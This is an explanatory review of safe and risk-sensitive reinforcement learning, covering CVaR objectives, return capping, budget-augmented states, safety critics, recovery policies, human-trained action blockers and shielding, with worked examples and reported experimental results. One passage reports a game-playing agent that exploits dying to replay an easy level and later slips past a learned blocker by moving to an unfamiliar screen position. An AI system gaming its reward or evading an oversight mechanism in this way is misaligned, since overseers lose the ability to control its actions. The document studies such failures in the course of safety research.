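CVaR also offers some protection against wrong probabilities. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) cites a 2015 proof that CVaR equals the average return when an adversary may change the environment's transition probabilities within certain limits. At α = 0.05, the adversary can make a bad run up to twenty times as likely. A robot that maximises CVaR at this level is therefore prepared for a ramp much more slippery than its data suggest.

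### Weighting disappointments above pleasant surprises

In 2002, Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed changing the learning rule instead of the formula for the objective. The ordinary rule moves the estimate Q towards each new return by the same proportion, whether the return is better or worse than expected. Theirs uses a parameter κ, which is between 0 and 1 for a cautious agent:

Q ← Q + η (1 − κ) [G − Q] if the return is better than expected

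Q ← Q + η (1 + κ) [G − Q] if it is worse

With κ = 0.5, outcomes that are worse than expected get three times the weight of those that are better. If Q for the ramp is 5 and η is 0.1, one fall lowers Q to 2.75, compared with 3.5 under the ordinary rule. The robot then needs sixteen good runs, rather than four, to bring the estimate back above the corridor's 4. With a small step size, the estimate settles near 2.95 for the ordinary ramp and 2.77 for the steep one, so the robot prefers the corridor to both. As κ approaches 1, the estimates drop towards the worst possible return.

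This rule is easy to add to Q-learning and needs no stored record. But κ is hard to choose because the resulting estimate, unlike an average over the worst 5 per cent of runs, has no simple interpretation.

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

A single Q-value cannot show how bad the worst runs are. Distributional reinforcement learning instead predicts the distribution of possible returns. In a common version, the network outputs several quantiles for each state. The 5 per cent quantile is the return that only 5 per cent of runs fall below. The average of the quantiles below α approximates CVaR.

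Training these outputs also treats good and bad surprises unequally, but each update depends only on the surprise's direction, not its size. For the quantile at level α, a return above the current estimate raises the estimate by ηα, and a return below lowers it by η(1 − α). At the 5 per cent level, steps down are nineteen times as large as steps up, so the estimate settles where returns above it are nineteen times as common as returns below it.

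Before the run ends, the agent can add the reward it has just received to a random draw from the predicted returns of the next state and treat the sum as a sample of the return. Errors in the predicted tail then spread back to earlier states, along with the rest of the prediction.

The number of outputs limits how rare a disaster the network can represent. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses ten quantiles, at levels from 5 to 95 per cent. On the steep ramp, where one run in 200 ends in a fall, all ten quantiles would equal 5, and the predicted distribution would contain no falls.

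### Why a CVaR agent must remember its losses

An agent can predict future returns perfectly and still fail to maximise CVaR over a whole episode. Suppose an agent first loses either 0 or 10, with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure loss of 4 and a gamble that loses 15 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. It aims to minimise the average of the worst half of its total losses.

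| Policy | Losses in the worst half of runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 14 every time | 14 |
| Always gamble | 25 in a fifth, 15 in a fifth, 10 in the rest | 14 |
| Gamble only after the good start | 15 in a fifth, 14 in the rest | 14.2 |
| Gamble only after the bad start | 25 in a fifth, 10 in the rest | 13 |

The best policy gambles after a bad start, when the agent has already lost 10, and plays safe after a good one. As long as the agent plays safe after a good start, every run with a bad start falls in the worst half, whether the agent then gambles or not. Only the average loss of those runs matters, and the gamble loses 3 on average while the safe choice loses 4. After a good start, the safe choice gives a total loss of 4, which keeps the run out of the worst half. Gambling would sometimes raise the total to 15 and put the run in the worst half.

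An agent that doesn't know its first loss must behave the same way after both starts. Choosing at random whether to gamble doesn't help, because the result is exactly 14 whatever fraction of runs it gambles on. Remembering the first loss, a single number, lowers the result to 13.

An agent that knows its first loss but applies CVaR only to the second step also fails to find the best policy. In the worst half of the gamble's outcomes, two-fifths are losses of 15 and the rest are 0, so the average loss is 6, compared with 4 for the safe option. Adding the first loss raises both figures by the same amount, so the agent chooses the safe option whichever first loss it had.

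### A running total is enough

Remembering the whole history would be impractical in a long task. Bäuerle and Ott proved in 2011 that a CVaR agent needs only the ordinary state and a running total. Wang and colleagues describe the total as a budget that starts at b, the threshold in the CVaR formula, and falls with each reward. For losses, the formula becomes:

CVaR = min over b of { b + E[max(0, L − b)] / α }

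where L is the total loss. The agent starts with an allowance b, subtracts each loss as it occurs, and tries to minimise the average amount by which it overspends.

In the example, let b = 10. After the good start, the agent has 10 left. It never overspends with the safe choice, but with the gamble it overspends by 5 with probability 0.2, or by 1 on average, so it makes the safe choice. After the bad start, it has nothing left. It overspends by 4 with the safe choice and by an average of 3 with the gamble, so it gambles. Overspending averages 1.5 across the two starts, and the formula gives 10 + 1.5 / 0.5 = 13.

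For a fixed b, this is an ordinary MDP with a larger state, known as the augmented state, and standard methods can solve it. The designer must also search for the right b, because this starting allowance determines how the agent uses its running total. With b = 12, for example, the agent has 2 left after the bad start and plays safe both times, which gives 14.

Bastani and colleagues extended the result to every objective that is a weighted average of quantiles, including VaR and CVaR. If two histories lead to the same state at the same time with the same total, any later course of action gives them the same possible final totals, so the agent can treat them alike without doing worse. Exact planning is difficult because the running total can take any value in a continuous range, but Bastani and colleagues also proved that rounding it finely enough makes the resulting loss in the objective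 as small as desired.

Exponential utility is an exception because the agent doesn't need a running total. Since exp(β(x + y)) equals exp(βx) × exp(βy), a past loss multiplies every option's score by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged, at least without discounting. The agent would therefore make the same choice after either start in the example. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether earlier losses should affect its choices.

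### Risk over the whole episode or at every step

Static CVaR averages the worst total returns. Dynamic, or iterated, CVaR applies this kind of average at each step to everything that may follow. It needs no running total of past rewards, and a plan that is best at the start remains best later.

Applying the risk measure at every step is simpler, but it can greatly overstate the risk of a whole episode. Suppose a robot makes ten independent movements, each with a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 1. In the worst tenth of episodes, the robot loses about 2.8 in total on average. A planner that takes the worst tenth at every step counts a loss of 1 each time, for a total of 10, although the chance of actually losing 10 is one in ten billion. The same α therefore means something very different in the two objectives, and the gap between their values grows with the length of the task.

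Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) note in *Return Capping* that much of the work on CVaR with distributional reinforcement learning uses the dynamic version. They chose the static version because its level of caution is easier to interpret, and they cite earlier findings that dynamic CVaR can make agents too cautious or too optimistic.

Under static CVaR, the agent in the example gambles after the bad start, although an agent with the same α that considered only the rest of the episode would refuse. This is reasonable if a company cares about its total loss for the day. It is much less reasonable if the first loss was an injury to one person and the second would be an injury to another, because the first injury makes the agent more willing to risk the second. In that case, a designer has good reason to prefer a step-by-step measure or to keep the harms separate.

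### Learning from the worst runs

The standard way to train a policy for static CVaR is a policy-gradient method that Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2015. The procedure runs N episodes, keeps the worst αN, and changes the policy in the direction

(1 / αN) × sum over the kept runs of (R − VaR) × (gradient of the log-probability of the run's actions)

R is the return of a run, and the procedure estimates VaR from the batch. R − VaR is negative or zero for every run the procedure keeps, so the update makes the actions in the worst runs less likely and cannot directly reinforce a good run.

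At α = 0.05, this discards 95 per cent of the data. If a robot finds a safe new route on three of 100 runs, those three are unlikely to be among the five that training uses. Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success" in 2022. Learning can also stop completely if the five worst runs all time out with the same return, because R then equals VaR for each of them and the update is zero.

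Greenberg and colleagues suggested training for the average return first and then gradually shifting the focus to the worst returns. Mead and colleagues object that the agent can get stuck on the policy with the best average when the cautious policy is very different. For example, a robot that has learned to take the ramp may never learn to use a long corridor on the other side of the building.

Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions, and proved that any algorithm's regret on its hardest problem grows at least in proportion to 1/√α. Reaching a given average shortfall per episode at α = 0.05 can therefore take about twenty times as many episodes as when the agent maximises the average. Discarding runs shrinks the data by the same factor, so better methods can't be guaranteed to help on every problem,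 but they can help when good runs contain information about how to avoid bad ones.

### Return capping

Mead and colleagues keep every run and instead cap its return at a value C. The agent maximises the average of min(R, C), so it gains nothing from raising a return that is already above the cap, but it still gains from avoiding a disaster. They prove that if C is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises the capped average also has the best possible CVaR. In the two-stage example, counting every total loss below 10 as 10 makes the safe choice better after the good start, with an average loss of 10 against 11 for the gamble. After the bad start, the gamble is better, with an average loss of 13 against 14 for the safe choice.

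The method also splits the capped return into rewards for each step. The reward at a step is the increase in the capped total, so if the total is 4, the cap is 5 and the agent earns 3, it receives a training reward of 1. Calculating this reward also requires a running total.

The right cap depends on a policy the agent hasn't learned yet. The program therefore moves C towards the VaR of the latest batch after each update, but never below a minimum the designer sets. Without that minimum, a poor initial policy could produce a cap so low that most runs get the same score.

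One test was a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80 per cent chance of winning. Betting everything each time maximises its average winnings but loses all its tokens in about 74 per cent of games. With α = 0.2, an agent trained with the ordinary CVaR gradient learned to bet almost nothing and had a CVaR close to zero. Return capping produced a better policy than either this method or CVaR-PPO, a version of PPO that trains only on the worst runs.

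In a maze, the short route to the goal passes a guard who is present 20 per cent of the time and imposes a penalty averaging 32. The agent's objective was the average of its worst 5 per cent of runs, which favours the long way round. Mead and colleagues trained six agents with each method:

| Method | Took the long, safe route | Took the short, risky route | Did not learn to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
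| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Return capping had a smaller advantage in other tasks. In a second maze, CVaR-PPO always found the safe route but took about twice as many steps. In a driving task, six of eight CVaR-PPO agents learned about as well as agents trained with return capping, and the other two never learned to reach the goal. Return capping therefore seems to improve the reliability of training more than the quality of the policies that succeed.

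The minimum cap matters a great deal in some tasks. In both mazes, setting it to the theoretically recommended value made agents settle on the short route, and a much lower minimum worked better. Mead and colleagues suggest that with a low cap, an untrained agent has no reason to prefer a shorter route, so it explores enough to find the safe one. In a spacecraft-landing task, a low minimum didn't work reliably, so they set it using an agent trained for average return, which took another 400,000 steps.

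### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage speed up learning by adding a second training signal. CVaR doesn't split into a series of smaller CVaR problems, one per step, but a quantile does, provided that its level can change along the way. Because CVaR is also the average of all quantiles below α, they maximise

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × (average quantile below α)

The two terms are equal, so combining them leaves the objective unchanged, but the program estimates their gradients differently. The first estimate uses only the worst runs, while the second uses every run and can reinforce good ones.

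For the second estimate, a network predicts the quantiles of the return from each state. At the start of a run, the program picks a level below α and records the return the network predicts at that level. After each step, it subtracts the reward received and finds the level at which the return predicted from the next state equals the remainder. A poor reward leaves a larger remainder, which raises the level, so training judges the next action by luckier outcomes. The changing level serves the same purpose as the remaining allowance in the two-stage example, where the agent gambles after a bad start.

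The program uses this record only in training. The finished policy takes only the ordinary state as input, because Luo and Delage wanted a simpler policy that is easier to learn. In the two-stage example, such a policy could do no better than 14 unless the state happened to reveal the first loss.

Luo and Delage compared their combined method with return capping and the ordinary CVaR gradient over ten seeds on three tasks, updating the policy after every 20 runs. In their maze, with α = 0.1, the ordinary gradient learned from only two of the 20 runs at each update and failed to find a reasonable policy. The combined method quickly settled on the safe route. Return capping earned high returns but did not find the safe route with every seed. However, Luo and Delage fixed its cap at the theoretically correct value, which Mead and colleagues had found to work badly in mazes, so return capping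 might have done better with a lower cap.

In the other two tasks, with α = 0.2, an agent had to land a spacecraft or balance a pole. Part of each environment added zero-mean random noise to the reward. In the landing task, only the combined method came close to always avoiding the noisy side. In the balancing task, it avoided the noise and earned high returns, while the ordinary gradient also avoided it but learned more slowly. These tasks don't show how well an agent trades reward for safety, because avoiding zero-mean noise need not lower the average return. For this reason, Mead and colleagues had added a bonus of 70 to the noisy side of their landing task.

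Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point. In the landing and balancing tasks, they reduced ω to zero during training, so the final stage used the ordinary CVaR gradient.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

A designer may have a definite limit in mind instead of a fraction of bad runs. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, make the remaining safety budget part of the agent's state. The name stands for "safety augmented". The budget z starts at d and changes after each step:

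z ← (z − cost) / γ

In the experiments, the discount factor for cost was 1, so the program subtracted each cost from the remaining budget, z. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its ordinary reward. Once z falls below zero, it receives a fixed penalty of −n at every remaining step. These changes affect only the environment, so engineers can combine them with almost any learning algorithm. Some other systems switch to a fallback policy based on the running cost, but here the policy itself learns to act more carefully as the budget runs out.

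With an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one, if any policy can. This is a much stronger requirement than a limit on the average or on CVaR. Suppose total losses in the two-stage example must never exceed 15. The best policy is then to gamble only after a good start, when the worst total is exactly 15, because gambling after a bad start could bring the total to 25. This policy has the highest CVaR loss of the four in the table. In this example, the strict limit makes the agent more careful after an early loss, whereas minimising CVaR makes it bolder, even though both agents track the same total.

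Sootla and colleagues tested the method on several simulated robots. In one task, Car Goal, a robot has to reach a goal near an unsafe region. The table compares the method's training results on this task with the earlier figures for TRPO-Lagrangian and with results for CVaR-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier to limit the average of the worst 1 per cent of costs.

| Method | Task reward | Mean cost | 90% of episodes cost at most | 99% of episodes cost at most |
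|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté (with TRPO) | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |

Sauté earned about 3 per cent less reward than TRPO-Lagrangian and avoided nearly all of the cost. This is weaker evidence against the multiplier than it seems, because Sootla and colleagues set the cost limit at about the average cost of an agent with no constraint, which was 19.88 on this task. TRPO-Lagrangian was therefore already within its limit, and its objective gave little incentive to reduce cost further. CVaR-Lagrangian is a fairer comparison because it also targets the worst episodes. It did almost as well as Sauté on average, but its worst episodes were much worse.

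Sauté did not achieve its theoretical guarantee here. At least 99 per cent of its episodes had no cost, so a mean of 0.22 implies that the others had an average cost of at least 22. Once the budget is exhausted and z is negative, the agent receives −n whatever it does, so it has no incentive to limit further harm, which may contribute to these high-cost episodes. An agent that minimises CVaR would still have a reason to prefer a total cost of 25 to one of 60.

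On Reacher, a robot-arm task with a cost budget of 10, 99 per cent of Sauté's episodes had a cost of at most 9.12. CVaR-Lagrangian had a higher mean cost than TRPO-Lagrangian (7.81 against 6.44), but neither had converged, so the difference is little evidence of which objective is better.

Sootla and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time in a double-pendulum balancing task. Without the penalty, the agent behaved much like one with no constraint. When they kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget, the agent stayed well below the limit and did much worse at the task. It couldn't adjust its behavior to the remaining budget, so it had to be cautious all the time. In a simpler pendulum task, hiding the budget made little difference, because every episode started in nearly the same way and used up the budget at a similar rate.

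The size of the penalty, n, mattered less than it does for an ordinary fixed penalty. On the double pendulum, 95 per cent of episodes stayed under the cost budget of 40 for every n tested between 0 and 100,000. Even n = 0 deterred the agent, because it earned no further reward once it exceeded the budget. The average task score varied more, from about 72 to 84, and very large penalties produced more outliers. The agent observes how close it is to the limit, so the penalty has to make crossing the limit unattractive but does not have to balance each unit of cost against reward.

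Making the budget part of the state also lets an operator change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 and then run with budgets of 40 and 80 performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few violations. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 produced fewer violations. An operator can't make this change with a single multiplier, because training fixes the multiplier's effect in the policy.

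Each extra limit adds another number to the state, which can slow learning, and Sootla and colleagues tested only one limit at a time. The method also does not prevent violations during training, because an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment has to exceed the budget, probably many times, before it learns which actions use it up.

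## Exploring without causing the harm: safety critics, recovery policies and fallbacks

Most of the methods described so far aim for a policy that is safe once training ends, but a robot that learns in a real warehouse can do damage before then. Safe exploration means limiting harm during learning as well as afterwards. In a CMDP, every policy the agent runs during training must keep its expected cost within the budget d, although early policies may earn little reward.

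### Why the agent needs prior knowledge

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't guarantee that it will explore without causing harm. Suppose a robot comes to two identical doors, one leading to the loading bay and the other to an empty lift shaft. The shaft is on the left in one possible building and on the right in another, and nothing the robot has observed tells it which building it is in. Under any learning algorithm that always sends it through a door, the robot chooses the left door with the same probability p in both buildings. It therefore falls with probability p in the first building and 1 − p in the second, so its chance of falling is at least a half in one of them.

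The robot would be safe if it stayed in the corridor, but it would never learn which door leads to the loading bay. To explore without harm, it needs information from elsewhere, such as a floor plan, a person who knows the building or a record of earlier falls.

*Trial without Error* makes a similar argument about agents that learn without a model of their environment. Without prior knowledge, such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only by trying it or a similar one. An agent with a good model might do better, just as chemists know to avoid certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. But a model learned in safe places helps only if it also holds in dangerous ones, and in the example of the two doors it doesn't.

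### The safety critic

Many methods for safe exploration use a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a future violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define this risk by a recursive equation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. An episode ends at its first violation, so the factor 1 − c removes everything after it. If γ_risk is 1, the equation gives the probability of a violation at any later point in the episode. Smaller values give less weight to later violations.

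The critic learns from recorded transitions, each labelled to show whether a violation occurred. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the right-hand side of the equation. Like SARSA, the equation uses the actions the policy actually takes, so the estimate includes the risk of the policy's mistakes. The records must contain some violations, because otherwise a critic that predicts zero risk everywhere fits them perfectly.

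The agent may take an action only if the safety critic's estimate of its risk is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent may slow down at a corner if the estimated risk is 0.1, but may not cut the corner if the estimated risk is 0.35. A safety critic can therefore block an action before the agent takes it, whereas a danger predictor whose output is subtracted from the reward only discourages the action in later training.

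The discount factor determines how early the critic intervenes. If the robot is certain to go over an edge in k steps, its risk is γ_risk to the power k. With a threshold of 0.3, the critic starts blocking actions eleven steps before the edge at γ_risk = 0.9, but only one step before it at γ_risk = 0.5, which may be too late to brake. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when the factor is too high, high risk estimates spread so far from the obstacles that they no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

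### Recovery RL

When the critic blocks an action, the agent needs another one. Recovery RL trains a second policy to choose it. The task policy learns only to earn reward, while the recovery policy learns to choose the actions that the critic rates as least risky. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the agent takes it if the estimated risk is within the threshold. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. Neither policy has to trade reward against safety, so the method needs no multiplier.

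The prior knowledge in Recovery RL is a set of recorded transitions that includes violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent in different parts of the environment and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling the others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise once it was close. They trained the critic and the recovery policy on these recordings before the agent started on its task. The method therefore still involves violations, but it moves some of them to a stage where people can control them.

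Overriding the task policy complicates its training. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns left instead. If the training data contained only the left turn, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the outcome of the action taken, so in the task policy's data, driving at the wall leads to wherever the left turn ended. Without this relabelling, agents rarely completed the task.

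Across six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method, Recovery RL had a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times higher than the best of five earlier safe methods. On a physical surgical robot, which had to bring its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles, the ratio was three times higher, in three runs per method.

The agent learned about danger mostly from the recordings. In the block task, it performed much worse without training on them. Its performance fell far less when the researchers kept that training but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy afterwards. Training on 1,000 recorded transitions worked well in place of the usual 20,000, but training on fewer than 1,000 did not.

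### Conservative safety critics

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021) train an agent without recorded violations. The agent receives only a signal indicating whether it has failed. They accept that such an agent has to fail a few times, and they aim to keep its failure rate low.

A critic that has seen few failures may rate untried actions as safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore add a term to its training that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers that of actions already in the replay buffer. For a critic that is a simple table with one entry per action, this training settles at

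Q = T + α (π / β − 1)

T is the ordinary target, π is how often the current policy chooses the action, β is the action's share of the stored data for that state, and α sets the strength of the effect. Suppose there are two actions and α is 0.1. If the policy chooses the first action half the time but it makes up only a tenth of the data, its estimated risk rises by 0.4. The estimate for the second action, which makes up the rest of the data, falls by about 0.04. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but not for every action.

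To act, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk among those within the threshold. If none of the 100 is within the threshold, it takes the least risky one. It has no separate recovery policy, so if its policy proposes only dangerous actions, it will take one of them.

The threshold depends on recent experience:

ε = (1 − γ) (χ − average failures in the previous round)

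where χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and a recent failure rate of 0.04, the threshold is 0.0006. As failures approach the limit, the threshold shrinks to zero. Beyond the limit it is negative, so no action with a non-negative estimated risk can pass, and the agent always takes the least risky action it has drawn.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is at most χ plus some error terms. One error term grows with the size of the policy update and is divided by (1 − γ)², which multiplies the term by 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Updates must therefore be very small for the bound to be informative. On five simulated control problems, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods.

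### Blockers trained on human vetoes

A person who recognises danger in advance can supply examples of it without letting harm happen. In *Trial without Error*, a human overseer watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game and vetoed every catastrophic action. The program replaced each vetoed action with a safe one and penalised the agent. It also stored every state and action, labelled by whether the overseer had intervened. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate the vetoes, and it took over from the overseer for the rest of training.

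The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and as shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents with the Blocker caused none. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had been trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level was the catastrophe, the Blocker was less successful. Agents can score more in this game by dying at a particular moment, because they then repeat part of the easy first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position unlike the Blocker's training examples. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The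 researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight.

Human time limits how far this approach can go. The time needed is the time per label multiplied by the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker and the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds and the Blocker was trained on 120 catastrophes, with 166 observations for each, for a total of about four and a half hours. Supervision takes much longer with a safer agent because catastrophes are rarer. An agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone attempts only about one catastrophe in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken about 110 days.

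A player could also avoid all of these catastrophes at the last moment. The overseer only had to see that the paddle was about to enter the zone and move it up. An overseer would need to understand the game much better to prevent a mistake whose consequences appear hundreds of frames later.

| | Recovery RL | Conservative safety critic | Human-trained Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge supplied in advance | Recorded violations | None beyond a signal for failure | A person who recognises catastrophes before they happen |
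| What replaces a blocked action | An action from the recovery policy | Another action from the same policy | A safe action chosen in advance, or another choice by the agent |
| Violations needed for training | Some, under human control | Some, during exploration | None if the overseer never misses one |
| Main result | 2 to 20 times more successes per violation in simulation | Up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures | No catastrophes in two games, 50 times fewer per frame in a third |

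### SOOPER: exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete policy that is safe but not very good. Engineers can train such a policy in a simulator or on stored data, cautiously enough to allow for differences from the real environment. The method, SOOPER, uses this prior policy as a fallback while the agent learns a better one.

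SOOPER also learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks trained on the same experience, and SOOPER treats a prediction as uncertain where the networks disagree. It uses the model to estimate the further cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy to the end of the episode. At each predicted step, it adds the expected cost and a penalty proportional to the uncertainty. This penalty makes the estimate pessimistic where the agent has little experience.

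Before each action, the program adds this estimate to the cost so far. The agent takes the proposed action only if

cost so far + pessimistic further cost < budget

and otherwise takes an action from the prior policy. (The full rule also discounts later costs, which the following example ignores.) Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. If the estimate is 3, the total is 9 and the learned policy continues. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over. It also takes over at an estimate of exactly 4. The cost so far is a running total like the one in an augmented state, but here it decides which policy acts.

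The estimate assumes that the agent switches to the prior policy right after the proposed action. A total below 10 therefore means that the agent can take one more experimental step and still expect to finish within the budget if it follows the prior policy from then on. The program repeats the check at the next step. If the check fails, the agent follows the prior policy, whose expected cost the previous check already included. The first check relies on the prior policy being safe from the starting state.

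The agent can take more actions as it gains experience. Suppose the estimate of 5 consists of an expected cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 2. If further data reduce the penalty to 0.5, the total falls from 11 to 9.5 and the agent may take the action. Gathering such data can be useful even where rewards are low, because the data may show that a better route is safe.

The learned policy trains inside the model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the real program would hand control to the prior policy, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would have gone on to earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid a handover when it can safely earn more by itself. Training also adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, although the same uncertainty raises the estimated cost when the agent acts in the real environment.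 Because the budget only affects when a run ends, standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can train the policy without a multiplier.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the combined policy meets the budget in every training episode. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Random disturbances to the next state follow a normal distribution.
- Small changes in state or action cause only limited changes in the next state, the reward and the cost, and the designer knows these limits.
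- The true dynamics belong to a class of functions with a known bound on their complexity, and the model's error ranges contain the true dynamics.
- The prior policy meets the budget under every version of the dynamics that is plausible at the start.

The assumption about small changes rules out cases like the two doors, where two actions that look the same have completely different results. The agent is justified in extrapolating from safe experience only because the designer has assumed that the environment contains no such cases.

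A second theorem shows that, if the environment is regular enough, the agent's total shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average shortfall per episode tends towards zero. Some earlier methods guaranteed a good policy only at the end of training and could perform arbitrarily badly before that.

The safety guarantee covers expected cost, so it still allows rare, large harms, as the multiplier methods do. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states and learning without resets between episodes for later work.

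In experiments, SOOPER started with prior policies trained under altered dynamics and continued learning under the true ones. It met the constraint throughout learning on five simulated tasks, with five runs each, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of the other methods that stayed within the limit. Two of the three comparison methods don't guarantee safety during learning, so the comparison with SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy, is more informative. SOOPER also met the constraint when it controlled a cart and pole from camera images, and when its prior policy came from two million stored transitions of a navigation task.

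The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car learned to earn roughly twice the prior policy's reward while its measured cost stayed within the constraint throughout. This is good evidence that the method can cope with delays and noise that a simulator reproduces poorly. It supports the theorem less strongly, because the proof requires a known complexity bound, which neural networks lack.

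### Shielding with Gaussian processes

SOOPER limits the expected cost of an episode, whereas shielding methods try to keep the agent inside a safe region at every step. They check each proposed action and replace it with a backup action if it fails. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a shield with a Gaussian process learned from the agent's own experience. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a range for each prediction, which is narrow near observed data and wide far from them.

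Their method needs a backup controller and an invariant set, which is a region that the system never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. For a pole on a cart, the region might be a small range of angles and speeds from which a simple controller can always keep the pole upright. Staying inside this region would be safe but very restrictive, so the shield also lets the agent leave it if it can get back.

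For each proposed action, the program predicts where the system will be after that action and then after each of the next N steps under the backup controller. Each prediction is a region that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. The agent may take the action if all these regions are within the safe limits and the last one is inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

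The designer chooses the tolerated chance of error at each step, and these chances add up over an episode. At one in 10,000 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90 per cent. Calculating the regions directly is much cheaper than checking such small probabilities by simulation. To be 99 per cent confident that an action fails less than once in 100,000 times, a program would need about 460,000 simulated runs without a failure. (Goodall and Belardinelli give a figure of 46,000, which fits a tolerance of one in 10,000.)

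The trained agents were compared with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on ten tasks. The table gives results for four of these tasks, with the probability of staying safe in brackets.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, target speed | 30.7 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Harder obstacle course | 22.9 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
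| Hopper | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

The shielded agents were safe on all ten tasks at the end of training, though on some tasks they earned much less reward. The comparison favours the shield because the other two methods receive no backup controller or invariant set. The figures also provide little evidence about safe exploration, because they describe only trained agents. The shielded agents did commit violations earlier in training, because the safety guarantee assumes accurate ranges and the Gaussian process did not yet have enough data to give them.

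The result for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forward, is weaker than its 1,000 points suggest. The robot earned them for staying upright, and the backup controller chose every action because the shield intervened at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such limits to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the verified region, and they note that verifying a large enough region for complex robots remains an open problem.

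### What zero violation requires

Recent theory makes the role of prior knowledge precise. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with finite numbers of states and actions, several rewards to balance, and limits on cost. Their algorithms use optimistic estimates of reward, which encourage exploration, and pessimistic estimates of cost. What they can guarantee depends on what the agent knows at the start:

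| Known at the start | Guarantee, with high probability |
|---|---|
| A policy strictly within every limit, and its costs | No policy run during learning violates a limit |
| Such a policy, but not its costs | The same, after cautious estimation of its costs |
| Neither, although such a policy exists | Total violation stays below a constant, however long learning continues |

In the last case, the agent first has to find a strictly safe policy and may violate the limits while searching for it. This agrees with the example of the two doors. Prior knowledge removes the initial harm, and without it these algorithms can at best stop the harm from growing.

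The known policy must be strictly within the limits because the agent needs some room to experiment. Suppose the limit is an expected cost of 10, the known policy costs 6, and an unknown policy could cost as much as 100. An agent that tries the unknown policy at random on 4 per cent of episodes has an expected cost of at most 9.76. If the known policy cost exactly 10, the agent could not safely try the unknown one at all. The algorithms improve on this simple scheme by using what they learn about each state and action to tighten the cost estimates.

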